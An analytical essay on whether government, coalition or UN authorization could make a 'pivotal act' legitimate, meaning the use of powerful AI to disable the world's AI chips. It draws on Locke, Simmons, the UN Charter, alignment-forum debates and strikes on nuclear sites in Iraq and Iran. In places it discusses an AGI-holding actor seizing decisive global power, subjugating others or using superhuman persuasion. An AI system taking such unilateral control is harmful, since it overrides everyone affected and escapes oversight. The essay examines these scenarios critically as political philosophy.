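# Whether authorization by a government or coalition would make a pivotal act legitimate

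## The charge of usurpation and what permission could do about it

A pivotal act is one large, deliberate step, taken with powerful AI, that ends the danger of anyone else building uncontrolled AI. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It usually involves AGI (artificial general intelligence), AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. In the standard example, whoever first controls such a system uses it to disable every AI chip in the world. That would settle a question for some eight billion people, nearly all of whom had no part in the decision. A natural complaint is that the executor, the body that carries out the act, had no right to make that decision. One possible answer is that a government, an alliance of democracies, a treaty between great powers or the United Nations might authorize the act in advance. Whether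 that would help depends on what the complaint is and on what an authorizer is able to grant.

### What a pivotal act is

The best-known statement of the idea is in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment. His usual example was "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train and run large AI models). He said he did not advocate it and meant it as a mild overestimate of the power needed. He argued that such an act is necessary because the technology spreads. Chips are everywhere, researchers keep publishing better algorithms, and he expected five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. In his view, a careful leader who merely builds a safe system, or a group of powers that all hold back, would therefore only delay the day when someone careless succeeds.

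Yudkowsky also denied that a pivotal act could be gentle. A system strong enough to stop every rival is strong enough to kill everyone if its makers got its goals wrong, and he wrote that he would accept one with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He was describing how little he would ask of alignment research and how far he thought it was from achieving even that. But anyone who authorized such an act would still be approving a risk to other people's lives as well as the destruction of their property.

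Alignment researchers first applied "pivotal" to any event, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later, and by late 2021 they had narrowed it to events that decisively improve humanity's odds. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* complains that people now stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. Under the strict definition, neither bombing one data centre nor banning chip exports for five years is a pivotal act. The charge of usurpation applies chiefly to pivotal acts that shut down other people's projects. Some pivotal acts would not stop anyone, such as using AI to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at ten thousand times normal speed until they solve alignment.

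People who agree that the world should stop dangerous projects still disagree about who should stop them. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) to laboratories planning such an act, but accepted that humanity should have the means to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since turned to diplomacy. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have governments agree to halt such projects. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at every mental task.

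### The charge

John Locke, the English philosopher who grounded political power in consent, gave "usurpation" a precise sense. In chapter XVII of the *Second Treatise*, Locke (1690) wrote that a usurper has got "into the possession of what another has right to". Applied to a pivotal act, the charge is that whoever carries it out takes power that others have a right to.

1. Anyone who exercises a power that someone else has the right to exercise is a usurper.
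2. The executor of a pivotal act exercises a power over everyone: it decides whether others may build advanced AI, and what dangers everyone will run so that they cannot.
3. The right to exercise that power belongs to the people it affects, acting together or through bodies they have empowered.
4. The executor is neither all those people nor a body they have empowered to do this.
5. So the executor is a usurper.

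A good outcome would not make any of these premises false. A mandate, meaning permission given in advance, by a stated procedure, for a stated act within stated limits, would make the fourth false, provided the authorizer held the right in the first place.

Locke's example of a royal officer shows why that proviso matters. The officer may arrest a man on the king's writ, but he may not break into the man's house to do so, because the law never gave the king the power to order that. A command from someone without authority is "as void and insignificant as that of any private man". By the same reasoning, a government can license a laboratory to do whatever the government itself has a right to do, such as closing data centres on its own territory. If the government has no right to close data centres in another country, it can't give the laboratory that right.

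The third premise is open to dispute, since no world constitution gives humanity the power in question. Locke held that states stand toward one another in a state of nature, with no common judge above them. His usurper is a domestic figure who takes an office that a community's laws had given to somebody else, so a defender of the pivotal act can reply that the executor has taken no such office, because none exists for the whole world. But if nobody has the right to decide for the whole world, an executor that does so anyway meets the first half of Locke's definition of tyranny, "the exercise of power beyond right, which nobody can have a right to". (The second half, that the tyrant rules for private advantage, may not apply.) The charge of usurpation also survives if humanity's supposed right is divided among countries. Brazilians have a right to decide whether Brazil runs data centres,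 and people in every other country have the same right over theirs, so an executor that disables every chip on Earth usurps some two hundred separate powers.

A rival project might threaten everyone, and stopping it might be as just as any war could be. But even in a just war, Locke allowed the victor power only over those who had joined in the aggression, not over their neighbours who had not. People who own chips but have never trained a dangerous model are in the neighbours' position.

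The passage in Locke most useful to the executor concerns highway robbery. A traveller may kill an armed robber who demands a purse with hardly a shilling in it, yet may not so much as hurt a man who cheats him of a hundred pounds. The courts can recover the money from the cheat, but the traveller has no time to appeal to them against the robber, and they could not restore his life. Human extinction would be an even greater irreparable loss, and if a rival were days from causing it, no court could act in time. How far this argument applies depends on disputed facts, such as how likely the catastrophe is and how soon it would come. It also depends on there being no time to ask permission, and an executor that has prepared the act for years has had time to ask.

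The rivals face much the same charge. Torres (2026) argues in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies generally are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people. If that is right, leaving the companies alone does not leave humanity in charge either, so inaction is not neutral. This gives the executor a reason to act against the companies, but not a right to govern everyone else.

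Gratitude afterwards would not be enough to legitimate a usurper on Locke's account. He held that a usurper has no title "till the people are both at liberty to consent, and have actually consented", and relief or silence is not actual consent. Liberty matters because Locke thought that a promise made at sword-point does not bind. An executor that had just disabled every rival system might hold the only AGI left, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the dangers of AI that obeys its owners, warns that people with such a system could use it to subjugate the rest of humanity. Those living under that power might say yes because they could not safely say no. Even free consent would confirm the usurper in a power he "hath till then usurped", which suggests that it gives title only from that day on and the original act remains a usurpation, so an executor that wants to avoid the charge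 altogether has to get permission first.

### Lawful, justified, legitimate

Having permission, having a good reason and acting legally are different things. An act is legal if it conforms to the applicable domestic or international law. The political philosopher A. John Simmons describes justification as rebutting objections, either that an alternative would be better or that the thing is wrong. Legitimacy is a right that a particular body holds over particular people. Simmons's *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) defines a state's legitimacy as the exclusive moral right to impose binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to coerce those who refuse.

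Simmons illustrates the gap with a business, which does not acquire a right to have you as a client and bill you merely by being efficient, generous or useful. If a licensed plumbing firm clears a blocked public drain, saves every basement in your street from flooding, and then sends you an invoice, you owe it nothing, because you never hired it. This is true even though the work was lawful and there was excellent reason to do it. If your neighbours had met the night before and voted to hire the firm, they would owe it payment, but you would owe your share only if something had given the meeting a right to commit you. If the town council had passed an ordinance making every household pay, the invoice would be lawful too, but you could still ask where the council got its right over you.

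Following Locke, Simmons argues that such a right comes from the actual history between the two parties, above all from free and informed consent, and lasts only while the holder keeps to the terms. He denies that popularity creates the right, because if legitimacy consisted in people's belief in it, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination or mind control. This is a practical concern when the executor controls an AI that could be far more persuasive than any human propagandist.

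On Simmons's account, the executor could still admit that it had no right to rule anyone and rest its whole defence on the emergency. Anyone may justifiably do some things in a crisis, whatever their standing. A passenger may push away a drowning swimmer who is about to swamp an overloaded lifeboat, though nobody appointed that passenger to decide who lives. But a pivotal act has to last much longer than a single shove. Factories can make new chips, and Yudkowsky himself argued that restraint only buys time unless progress in hardware and software stops across the whole Earth. To keep it stopped, the executor might have to forbid, inspect and punish for years. It would then be imposing duties on people, and on Simmons's account a good reason is not enough for that.

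Many philosophers reject the sharp line Simmons draws. On the view he traces to Immanuel Kant, people cannot enjoy secure rights without a common legal order, so everyone has a duty to enter one, and the reasons that justify the order also give it authority. In John Rawls's version, political power is legitimate when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens might be expected to endorse, whether or not anyone has endorsed it. A Kantian could therefore hold that a pivotal act on terms fair to everyone is legitimate without a vote, and might value a mandate mainly as evidence that the terms are fair. Simmons answers that what people ought to choose has a different moral force from what they have chosen. He also suspects that limiting the test to "reasonable" citizens excludes in advance anyone who would rather not join.

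Simmons argues that a state can protect its willing members while some people opt out, because a peaceful hold-out poses little threat to anyone. That argument is weaker for AI, because if one careless developer can kill everyone, hold-outs who keep building threaten everybody, and even a Lockean would say they have a duty to stop. Simmons also allows that a person can owe obedience to a state if membership is the only way to fulfil some other duty. Even so, the hold-outs could have a duty to stop endangering the world without having a duty to obey whichever laboratory or alliance gets to AGI first, and an authorizer would have to give them that second duty.

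The Lockean standard is severe. Simmons concludes that no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects, and a critic could fairly say that usurpation is no special objection to a pivotal act if it applies equally to ordinary taxation. But Simmons also thinks that a state can be legitimate toward some people and not others, and that states are more legitimate the closer they come to voluntary association, which makes comparison possible. If governments can consent for their citizens, a mandate from forty of them could make the act legitimate toward forty peoples but leave it a usurpation toward the states and peoples that it binds or harms and that took no part in authorizing it. Theorists disagree about how much consent is enough.

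### The Charter's rules on force

The United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the UN in 1945, contains the closest thing international law has to a standing procedure for such a mandate. Under Article 2(4), members may not threaten or use force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately. Five of the Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent. Under Chapter VII, the Council can determine that a threat to the peace exists, order measures short of force such as cutting trade and communications, and, if it considers those inadequate, authorize action by air, sea or land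 forces. These decisions take nine votes, including those of the permanent members, so each of the five has a veto. Regional bodies may not take enforcement action without the Council's authorization.

A state that destroyed another country's chips by force, without the Council's approval, would have trouble justifying this as self-defense under Article 51, since training a dangerous model is not an armed attack. Sabotage by software alone is a harder case, because the Charter does not define force. The Charter contains something close to Lockean consent. In Article 24 members agree that the Council acts on their behalf, and in Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions, so a state that loses the vote, or has no seat, has in a sense consented in advance. But it consented through its government, and to a general power to keep the peace, so it could deny that it had agreed to let the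 Council decide who may build AI.

The rules bind the strongest states only loosely. In January 2026 US forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Vilakazi (2026), in *Trump redefines legitimacy and shakes foundations of governance*, called the seizure a stress test for global and domestic governance. The United States and China, the two countries where the leading AI developers work, can each veto any Chapter VII measure against itself.

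### Five questions

Locke, Simmons and the Charter together suggest five questions to ask about any authorized use of force, or any plan for one. Few cases help answer all five.

1. Who decided, and by what rule? Locke counted as lawful only a ruler who came to power in the way the community's own laws prescribe. A procedure that the executor makes up for the occasion is worth little, even if everyone in the room votes yes.
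2. By what right did the decision bind outsiders? This is the question about the neighbours' meeting and the drain. The outsiders may have consented earlier, in a treaty for example, or the authorizer may claim some other ground, such as their duty not to endanger others.
3. Could outsiders object? Being heard and being able to block are different things. Under the Charter, the Council must invite a state that is party to a dispute to join the discussion, but the state gets no vote unless it has a seat.
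4. Did the executor keep to the terms? Consent to one act is not consent to the next. An executor with a mandate to disable the largest computing clusters has no mandate to police the internet, and if it does so it is back where it would have been with no mandate at all.
5. Who judged it afterwards? The conquered, Locke wrote, have "no arbitrator on earth to appeal to". A successful pivotal act could leave the executor stronger than any court or council that might hear a complaint, so the authorizer would have to name the judge, and secure the judge's power, before the act.

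## A private laboratory, alone or backed by a small state

A laboratory that carries out a pivotal act on its own has no mandate, so the charge of usurpation applies to it most directly. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised this problem early, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006). Yudkowsky was insisting that AI must follow a particular safe design, and Hibbard thought he was contemptuous of the government regulation that might enforce it. Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky's institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments had time to react. If not, he asked, who but a government could make everyone else use the design? Fifteen years later, a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum central to the alignment debate, asked Yudkowsky which government he had in mind.

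### An emergency pact with Singapore

The commenter asked whether a major government, or a coalition of them, would back the team that melted the world's GPU farms. Without such backing, the commenter expected the nearest authority to arrest the team as soon as the chips melted, confiscate its AGI and use it for other goals.

Yudkowsky was not very worried that a team carrying out a pivotal act would be arrested. In his deliberately unrealistic example, the team has microscopic machines that can find and destroy every GPU farm on the planet without hurting anyone. Such machines could melt other things almost as easily, and the team could let governments know this. But he could not see how anyone would get into that position. He expected the owners of big laboratories and their local governments to keep increasing an AI's power until it destroyed the world, as long as nobody seemed to be doing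 it on purpose, but he doubted that any of them would knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. The one exception he could picture was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suddenly making "an emergency pact with the Singaporean government".

The commenter did not think Singapore's backing would be enough. Many major governments would be tempted to seize the AGI and its team, and Singapore would face intense legal and diplomatic pressure for having destroyed so much of other people's valuable property. One reply was that governments would be much less inclined to threaten a country whose ally can find and melt arbitrary objects.

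A small state that backs a laboratory can most easily give it legal protection within its own borders. Singapore, for example, could pass a law permitting DeepMind's work on its territory, and its police would then have no reason to arrest anyone. But DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its owner, Google, is American, so other governments would still have power over its staff, computers and money. Abroad, the state's backing might make the legal problems worse. A private company that wrecks a data centre in Texas commits a crime. If it does so on a government's orders, that government is responsible too, and the United States could treat the sabotage as one state's use of force against another, which the UN Charter forbids.

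A small state's ability to protect a laboratory is more doubtful, and two recent cases suggest how much protection Singapore can offer. Manus, an AI agent startup, moved its headquarters and core team there from Beijing in the summer of 2025, and Meta bought the Singaporean company that December for $2 billion. This structure was supposed to insulate the deal from Beijing, according to European Business Magazine. In March 2026, China's chief economic planning body summoned the two founders to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. Semafor's *What China's biggest entrepreneurs don't get* says startups like Manus are expected to play for "Team China".

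In the other case, Singapore's police seized a $42 million house and froze assets while investigating the transfer of servers containing Nvidia AI chips to China, as the OECD's *Singapore Seizes Luxury Home in AI Chip Smuggling Probe* (2026) records. The charges are fraud and money laundering, which Singapore has its own reasons to punish, but the transfers breached US export controls. A government that pursues such a case has shown no willingness to help a company defy the US government.

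Neither Manus nor the alleged smugglers had a superweapon. Manus's founders had also gone to Beijing, where China could hold them, and a team that stayed in Singapore would be safer. But if the AGI is what keeps the great powers away, Singapore's protection comes from the laboratory and the pact adds none. A government that depends on a company for its survival can hardly refuse the company's next request. Singapore could not make the laboratory keep to the terms or put its staff on trial afterwards, so the pact would do badly on the last two of the five questions.

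The pact with Singapore adds no authority over outsiders. Singapore's government can consent for about six million people at most, and the pact would not change the position of chip owners in Brazil or India. The procedure would also be weak, since the laboratory would have made the agreement suddenly, in an emergency, and chosen Singapore because it might say yes.

Letting a laboratory choose which state authorizes it also weakens the check on mistakes. Suppose that the laboratory's AI is unsafe, and that any given small state has a 5% chance of missing the danger and approving its use. If the laboratory must persuade one particular state, it has a 5% chance of getting permission by mistake. If it can approach up to 20 states until one approves, and the states err independently, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That is also the chance that at least one of 20 laboratories would wrongly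 trust its own unsafe system, if each independently had a 5% chance of doing so and none needed permission.

A pact has some value because at least one body outside the company would have examined the plan while free to refuse it. Negotiating the pact in advance would also start work on the political problem. The commenter feared that this problem would go unsolved, even if researchers solved alignment, because nobody was working on it. Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was real and said he did not know how to solve it either, though it looked to him a lot less impossible than alignment.

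### Critch on who should hold the weapon

Under the heading "It Matters Who Does Things" in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch accepted that humanity should develop tools for destroying hardware, but rejected the idea that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build them. One example of such a tool is a non-nuclear device that emits an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that wrecks electronics. Humanity would use these tools in an emergency, for example if an AGI leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely.

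Critch shared his opponents' premises, with one change. They said that if the first group to build safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of those will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. Critch preferred to say "if the world allows", which doesn't imply that the first group must stop the others. He argued that a company will probably have other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential, neutral people who had doubted they were possible, and those people can then help bring in regulation.

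Most of his case against Idea B is about the harm of merely intending it. Staff leave and talk, so rivals will learn that the laboratory is prepared to invade their property. Those rivals will fear for their physical safety and take more risks to finish first. The laboratory has to hire people who can tolerate being everyone else's adversary, and they may come to distrust one another too. Once the laboratory has a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. If that system is secretly misaligned, putting it in charge of an invasion would be especially bad.

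A public mandate could reduce some of the harms Critch describes. If a treaty specified who could use the EMP devices and when, rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, and the people who maintained the devices would not need to see themselves as at war with the world. A hurried pact with Singapore would leave rivals just as frightened. It would also come too late, because these harms build up over the years a laboratory spends planning the act.

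Critch had originally written of "legitimate global regulatory efforts", but one commenter objected that the adjective suggested a global class of institutional managers using the word to attack anything they disliked. If you had developed a COVID test in 2020, people might have said that it didn't work, that it had bad side effects, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hadn't approved it, or that their boss wouldn't let them build it. Saying that the test "isn't legitimate" blends these complaints together, as if each implied the others. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback on the post and changed the phrase to "global regulatory efforts from a broader base of consensual actors".

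The commenter was right that people use the word loosely. The first two complaints about the test are about justification, and the third is about legality. The fourth, about a boss's authority over staff, comes closest to legitimacy, but none of the four is about whether the inventor has any right to make other people take the test. That is a separate complaint, and it would apply to a laboratory that wants to disable everyone's chips even if its AI worked perfectly and did no other damage, and the laboratory had a licence from its own government. Critch's new wording partly addresses this complaint by mentioning consent, but the "consensual actors" are those doing the regulating, who may not include the people who own the chips.

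Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) distinguishes a pivotal outcome from the single act that might produce it. His example of a good outcome is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of EMP emitters that shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. He would call it a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each supplied a part, with one designing the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions. He thought the process would be safer because it could happen piecemeal, and easier because it would cause less alarm, though he did not predict that humanity would manage it.

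Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are. Another commenter wondered what would happen if the system was in the United States and located a rogue AI in China or Russia.

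These questions expose a gap, but a pivotal process is still less open to the charge of usurpation than anything a laboratory could do alone. When Brazil installs emitters in Brazil, it uses authority it already has, and no country needs a right over any other until one refuses to join.

### The fire department and the UN

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded to a milder version of the charge, that it seems a little odd to make decisions with a huge impact on the rest of humanity without giving it a say. Bensinger thought the oddness mattered very little compared with the death of everyone. He wrote that a fire department isn't a government, and that sometimes you should put out the fire and then ask for everyone's input, because the building will burn down while people vote. By "fire" he meant only something about to kill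 all humans. He did not think that curing cancer, though urgent, would justify the same haste. He also saw no conflict between his view and involving governments.

The comparison with firefighters works against a laboratory with no mandate. Firefighters may break down your door because a public authority set up the fire department before the fire, told it what it could do and can discipline it later. Nobody votes during the fire because the town decided years earlier. A fire department is therefore a good model for Critch's Idea A. The laboratory is more like a neighbour with an axe, who may well be justified in breaking in if smoke is pouring from your windows. In the laboratory's case, though, many people do not agree that there is an emergency.

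Real firefighters also leave once the fire is out. Bensinger's firefighters would have to stay and stop the owner from lighting the stove, since he agreed that a pivotal act must begin an "ongoing process" and not just buy time. Other defenders of the pivotal act reply that the executor should avoid deciding what comes next. It should end the immediate danger without locking in its own values, or those of any company or country, and then pass the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. This is a better aim than ruling the world, but the executor would still choose the process and the date of the handover, and nobody could hold it to either.

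Bensinger also argued that slowing a careful team while it builds and aligns its AGI makes it more likely to cut corners or finish too late, since he expected careful projects to be well behind careless ones already. As an example, he said that when the FDA blocked COVID tests early in the pandemic, it prevented some harm from bad tests but caused much more by leaving people untested. This is a good reason not to make a laboratory start seeking permission in the last month of its project. But a laboratory that had obtained a mandate two years earlier would not be delayed, and Bensinger himself wanted people to debate pivotal acts openly and long in advance.

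Other readers doubted that anyone would ever grant a mandate. One commenter told Critch that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, in which they fear extinction and most organisations do not. Telling them that "this is the UN's job", the commenter argued, is no use if they cannot persuade the UN to care. Several people pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not banned it, despite having seen what it could produce and having many ideas for regulating it. Yudkowsky told Critch to get it banned first, as that should be vastly simpler than arming humanity against rogue AI.

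This forecast may be correct, but the UN's inaction does not give the laboratory any authority. It can strengthen the laboratory's plea of necessity, but only if somebody has asked the UN and others in earnest to act. MIRI has since begun asking, with its draft treaty.

The laboratory's own plan may also be no more practical. One sceptic argued that destroying the chips would make every government its enemy, and that governments would simply rebuild the factories. To prevent this, the laboratory would need an AI that could defeat all the world's armed forces, and would then have to govern, or win over the governments it had beaten. The sceptic did not think this was obviously easier than convincing governments in the first place. A defender of acting alone claimed instead that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of carrying one out by several orders of magnitude, even allowing for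 how others would react. Neither had much evidence, but if the sceptic is right, a laboratory that acts alone would have to become something close to a world government.

A more modest defence accepts Critch's warning about intentions. It holds that nobody should found a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team that finds itself with an AI capable of one should use it. Its proponent argued that a norm against doing so would bind only good people, and bad people would seize the chance anyway. The proponent accepted that a team might act before it was sure of its own AI, but thought ordinary cost-benefit calculation could handle this, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased. A team that has spent years on a system has a strong motive to believe that it works, which is at least one reason to expect bias. The arithmetic about the 20 laboratories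 also applies to teams with no bias.

### Obeying the law until a catastrophe

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theories of AI, set out the most careful terms for a project acting alone. She agreed with critics that a plan to act worldwide outside existing law looks hostile to many people, who might strike first. But the critics tended to assume that AI would progress slowly and that many groups would keep pace with one another. She asked what a cooperative project should do if one system could pull far ahead, nobody had managed to create a multinational effort, and the project could build an aligned AI by itself.

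Her answer was a set of public commitments. The most important, she thought, was never to make anyone predictably regret having supported the project or failed to oppose it. On Earth, the project would obey international law, and local law wherever the two were consistent. It would compensate any economy it disrupted. It would stay out of international conflicts unless intervening was absolutely necessary to prevent massive violations of international law and human rights. It would use superhuman powers of persuasion only to argue for valid conclusions by valid arguments, and never against the interests of the person being persuaded.

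The promise to obey the law had two exceptions. One would let certain prisoners, such as those facing execution, leave for colonies the project would build in space. The other, which bears directly on pivotal acts, would let the project break any law if this was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war or worse, and only as far as was necessary. Kosoy's example was a laboratory about to build an unaligned AI that would kill millions of people. If the project could neither persuade the laboratory to stop nor get the authorities to act in time, it could sabotage the laboratory.

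Kosoy's rule is close to what Locke allowed the traveller who meets an armed robber. The threat is immediate, the project has tried persuasion and gone to the authorities, and the force falls on the people causing the danger. The rule would not cover melting every GPU on Earth, because almost none of the owners are about to kill anyone. It therefore permits much less than a pivotal act, and the project might have to keep stopping dangerous laboratories for as long as people kept starting them.

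The team would still be judging whether its own project was necessary. One critic asked what evidence you would want from someone who had concluded, after a lot of philosophical thinking, that the world would end unless they did something extremely destructive. Kosoy answered that the only thing she absolutely had to know in advance was that her AI was aligned, and that she would know this from detailed mathematical theory backed by experiments. Such evidence might convince her team and any outsiders allowed to check it, but anyone else, such as a farmer in Kenya, would have to take the team's word for it. The critic also pointed out that a promise to spare supporters leaves room to punish everyone else, which would alarm a bystander who cannot tell which of two rival projects will win. Kosoy agreed that the commitments should rule out threats.

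The commitments also make the technical problem harder. MIRI's idea was to use the most limited AI that could do the job, perhaps one that could design tiny machines and little else. Kosoy's project needs an AI that can search for good plans within a long list of legal and moral limits, and she acknowledged that this assumes more about what people can align. A laboratory that can barely control its system may have no lawful plan.

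### Laboratories and governments in 2026

In 2022 Critch was relieved that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. A company planning one would have good reason to keep quiet, so their apparent disbelief was not strong evidence about their intentions. Their more recent dealings with governments and competitors show how they behave when someone else's decision obstructs them.

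Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to release systems that might cause catastrophic harm, arguing that others were racing ahead, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). Its author, who has joined protests against the AI race, called this endangerment and wanted prosecutors to consider charges against anyone building such systems. He also made the smaller demand that Anthropic promise to stop if the others do. Such a promise needs no mandate, because each company would be binding only itself.

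Anthropic has not simply deferred to its own government either. In 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two federal statutes, and Anthropic went to court. MINT Research (2026) reports that in August Judge Lin granted relief against one of the two designations but rejected the argument that a related presidential directive exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She also found that the steps taken by several agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, were not final enough to challenge. The other designation still stood, and Anthropic was contesting it in a different court.

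This dispute was over government business, which is far from seizing an AGI, but it shows that "deferring to the government" can mean several things. Anthropic resisted a cabinet member by appealing to a judge, who is part of the same government. If Hegseth had offered the company permission to disable China's data centres, a court might have found that he had no power to give it.

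## A single state: the strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025

A national government, unlike a laboratory, has armed forces and a recognised procedure for sending them into action. No government has yet carried out a pivotal act. But Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, to keep those countries from getting nuclear weapons. These are the closest precedents for one state destroying another's dangerous technology before anyone uses it. The attacks were far smaller than a pivotal act because each hit a limited set of targets in one country.

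### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq outside Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had won his cabinet's approval the previous October, over several ministers' objections. The Israeli parliament never voted on the plan. Opposition leader Shimon Peres had heard of it and wrote to Begin the month before the raid, urging him not to go ahead.

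Israel told the UN that it had acted in self-defence. Iraq had never made peace with Israel, and Begin's government believed that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, wanted the reactor's plutonium for bombs. Israel also expected the reactor to start up within months. Bombing it after that could have spread fallout over Baghdad, so the government argued that it could strike only before the reactor started up.

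The UN Security Council rejected this defence twelve days later. Its *Resolution 487 (1981)* strongly condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Iraq, unlike Israel, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It had also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which testified that they had worked satisfactorily. The Council called the raid a serious threat to the whole inspection system. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour, according to the Council's voting record. But the resolution imposed no penalty, and Israel never paid Iraq compensation.

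Scholars still disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapon. Its defenders point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the war that followed, thanked the man who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 for making that war easier. But inspectors who entered Iraq after the war found a large secret uranium enrichment programme that Iraq had built up during the 1980s.

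Dan Reiter, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that the raid had gained little time, because Osirak was a poor way to make plutonium. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's effort had been tentative and disorganised before the raid, and that the raid led Saddam to commit to a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff. If she is right, Begin's cabinet authorized an act that increased the danger. Nobody outside Israel could test the cabinet's forecast beforehand.

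### Self-defence before an attack

Lawyers distinguish anticipatory self-defence, a strike against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive self-defence, a strike against a danger that may arise later. Few accept preventive self-defence, but many accept anticipatory self-defence, even though the UN Charter mentions only an armed attack that "occurs".

The usual test for telling them apart comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The raid on Osirak fails this test, since Begin's cabinet had approved it more than seven months earlier.

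An authorized pivotal act would have trouble meeting Webster's test, because getting permission takes deliberation, and an executor that has had time to obtain a careful mandate has probably had time to try something other than force. The authorizer could avoid this problem by setting the conditions for the act long in advance, as a town does for its fire department.

Some governments prefer a looser test, under which a threat is imminent if the state has reached its last chance to stop it. That suits nuclear weapons better, because a state that waits until the missiles are on the launch pad may have waited too long. But the last chance depends partly on the attacker's weapons, so a country with a weak air force would gain the right to strike sooner than one with a strong air force. With AI, the last chance to stop a project might come well before it succeeds, because a superintelligence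 could defend itself. Any frightened government could then claim a right to attack whichever project was in the lead, and the executor's project would be an obvious target.

### Iran in 2025 and since

Israel used the last-chance argument to justify the bombing of Iran that it began on 13 June 2025. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, Danon and Sa’ar (2025) told the Security Council on Israel's behalf that this was the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They also described an armed conflict already under way, in which Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024. On this view, Israel was continuing an existing war and did not need to show that a new attack was imminent.

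The evidence was mixed. On the day before the bombing began, the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to cooperate fully with inspectors. Earlier that year, US intelligence agencies had judged that Iran could turn its enriched uranium into weapons-grade material within days. But they thought Iran was at least a year from putting it in a missile warhead and had not made a final decision to build a nuclear weapon. About eight months had passed since Iran's last missile attack on Israel.

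On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, three of Iran's main nuclear sites. The United States Mission to the United Nations, in its *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, called this collective self-defence, meaning the use of force to defend another state, in this case Israel. The American claim was therefore valid only if Israel's own claim of self-defence was. A commentary on Just Security, a website about law and national security, found it unconvincing and cited the principle that a state's capacity to destroy another does not by itself justify using force against it.

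At the Security Council's emergency meeting on the day of the US strike, only Israel clearly supported the bombing. Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that it was legal, though some other states criticised Iran's nuclear work. The New Region, a news site based in Iraqi Kurdistan, reported that Iran later complained to the UN and cited Resolution 487. That resolution was of little practical use. The United States had voted for it in 1981 to condemn Israel, but in 2025 it could veto any condemnation of itself, and the Council passed none.

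President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's main enrichment sites, while other assessments suggested that Iran could recover within months. A ceasefire followed within days, but the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The US government (2026) told the Council that it was addressing a "continuing threat", although it described its June 2025 strikes as "crippling". In 2025 it had said it was acting solely against the nuclear programme, but in its new letter it also complained about Iran's ballistic missiles and said the failed diplomacy had been meant to protect Iran's own citizens.

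The second campaign also became a war over shipping. After a ceasefire on 7 April, the United States blockaded Iranian ports. In June the two governments reached an interim deal under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The deal did not hold. By 4 December, the US blockade had turned back or diverted at least 163 vessels, commercial tankers were still coming under attack in the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump thought new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

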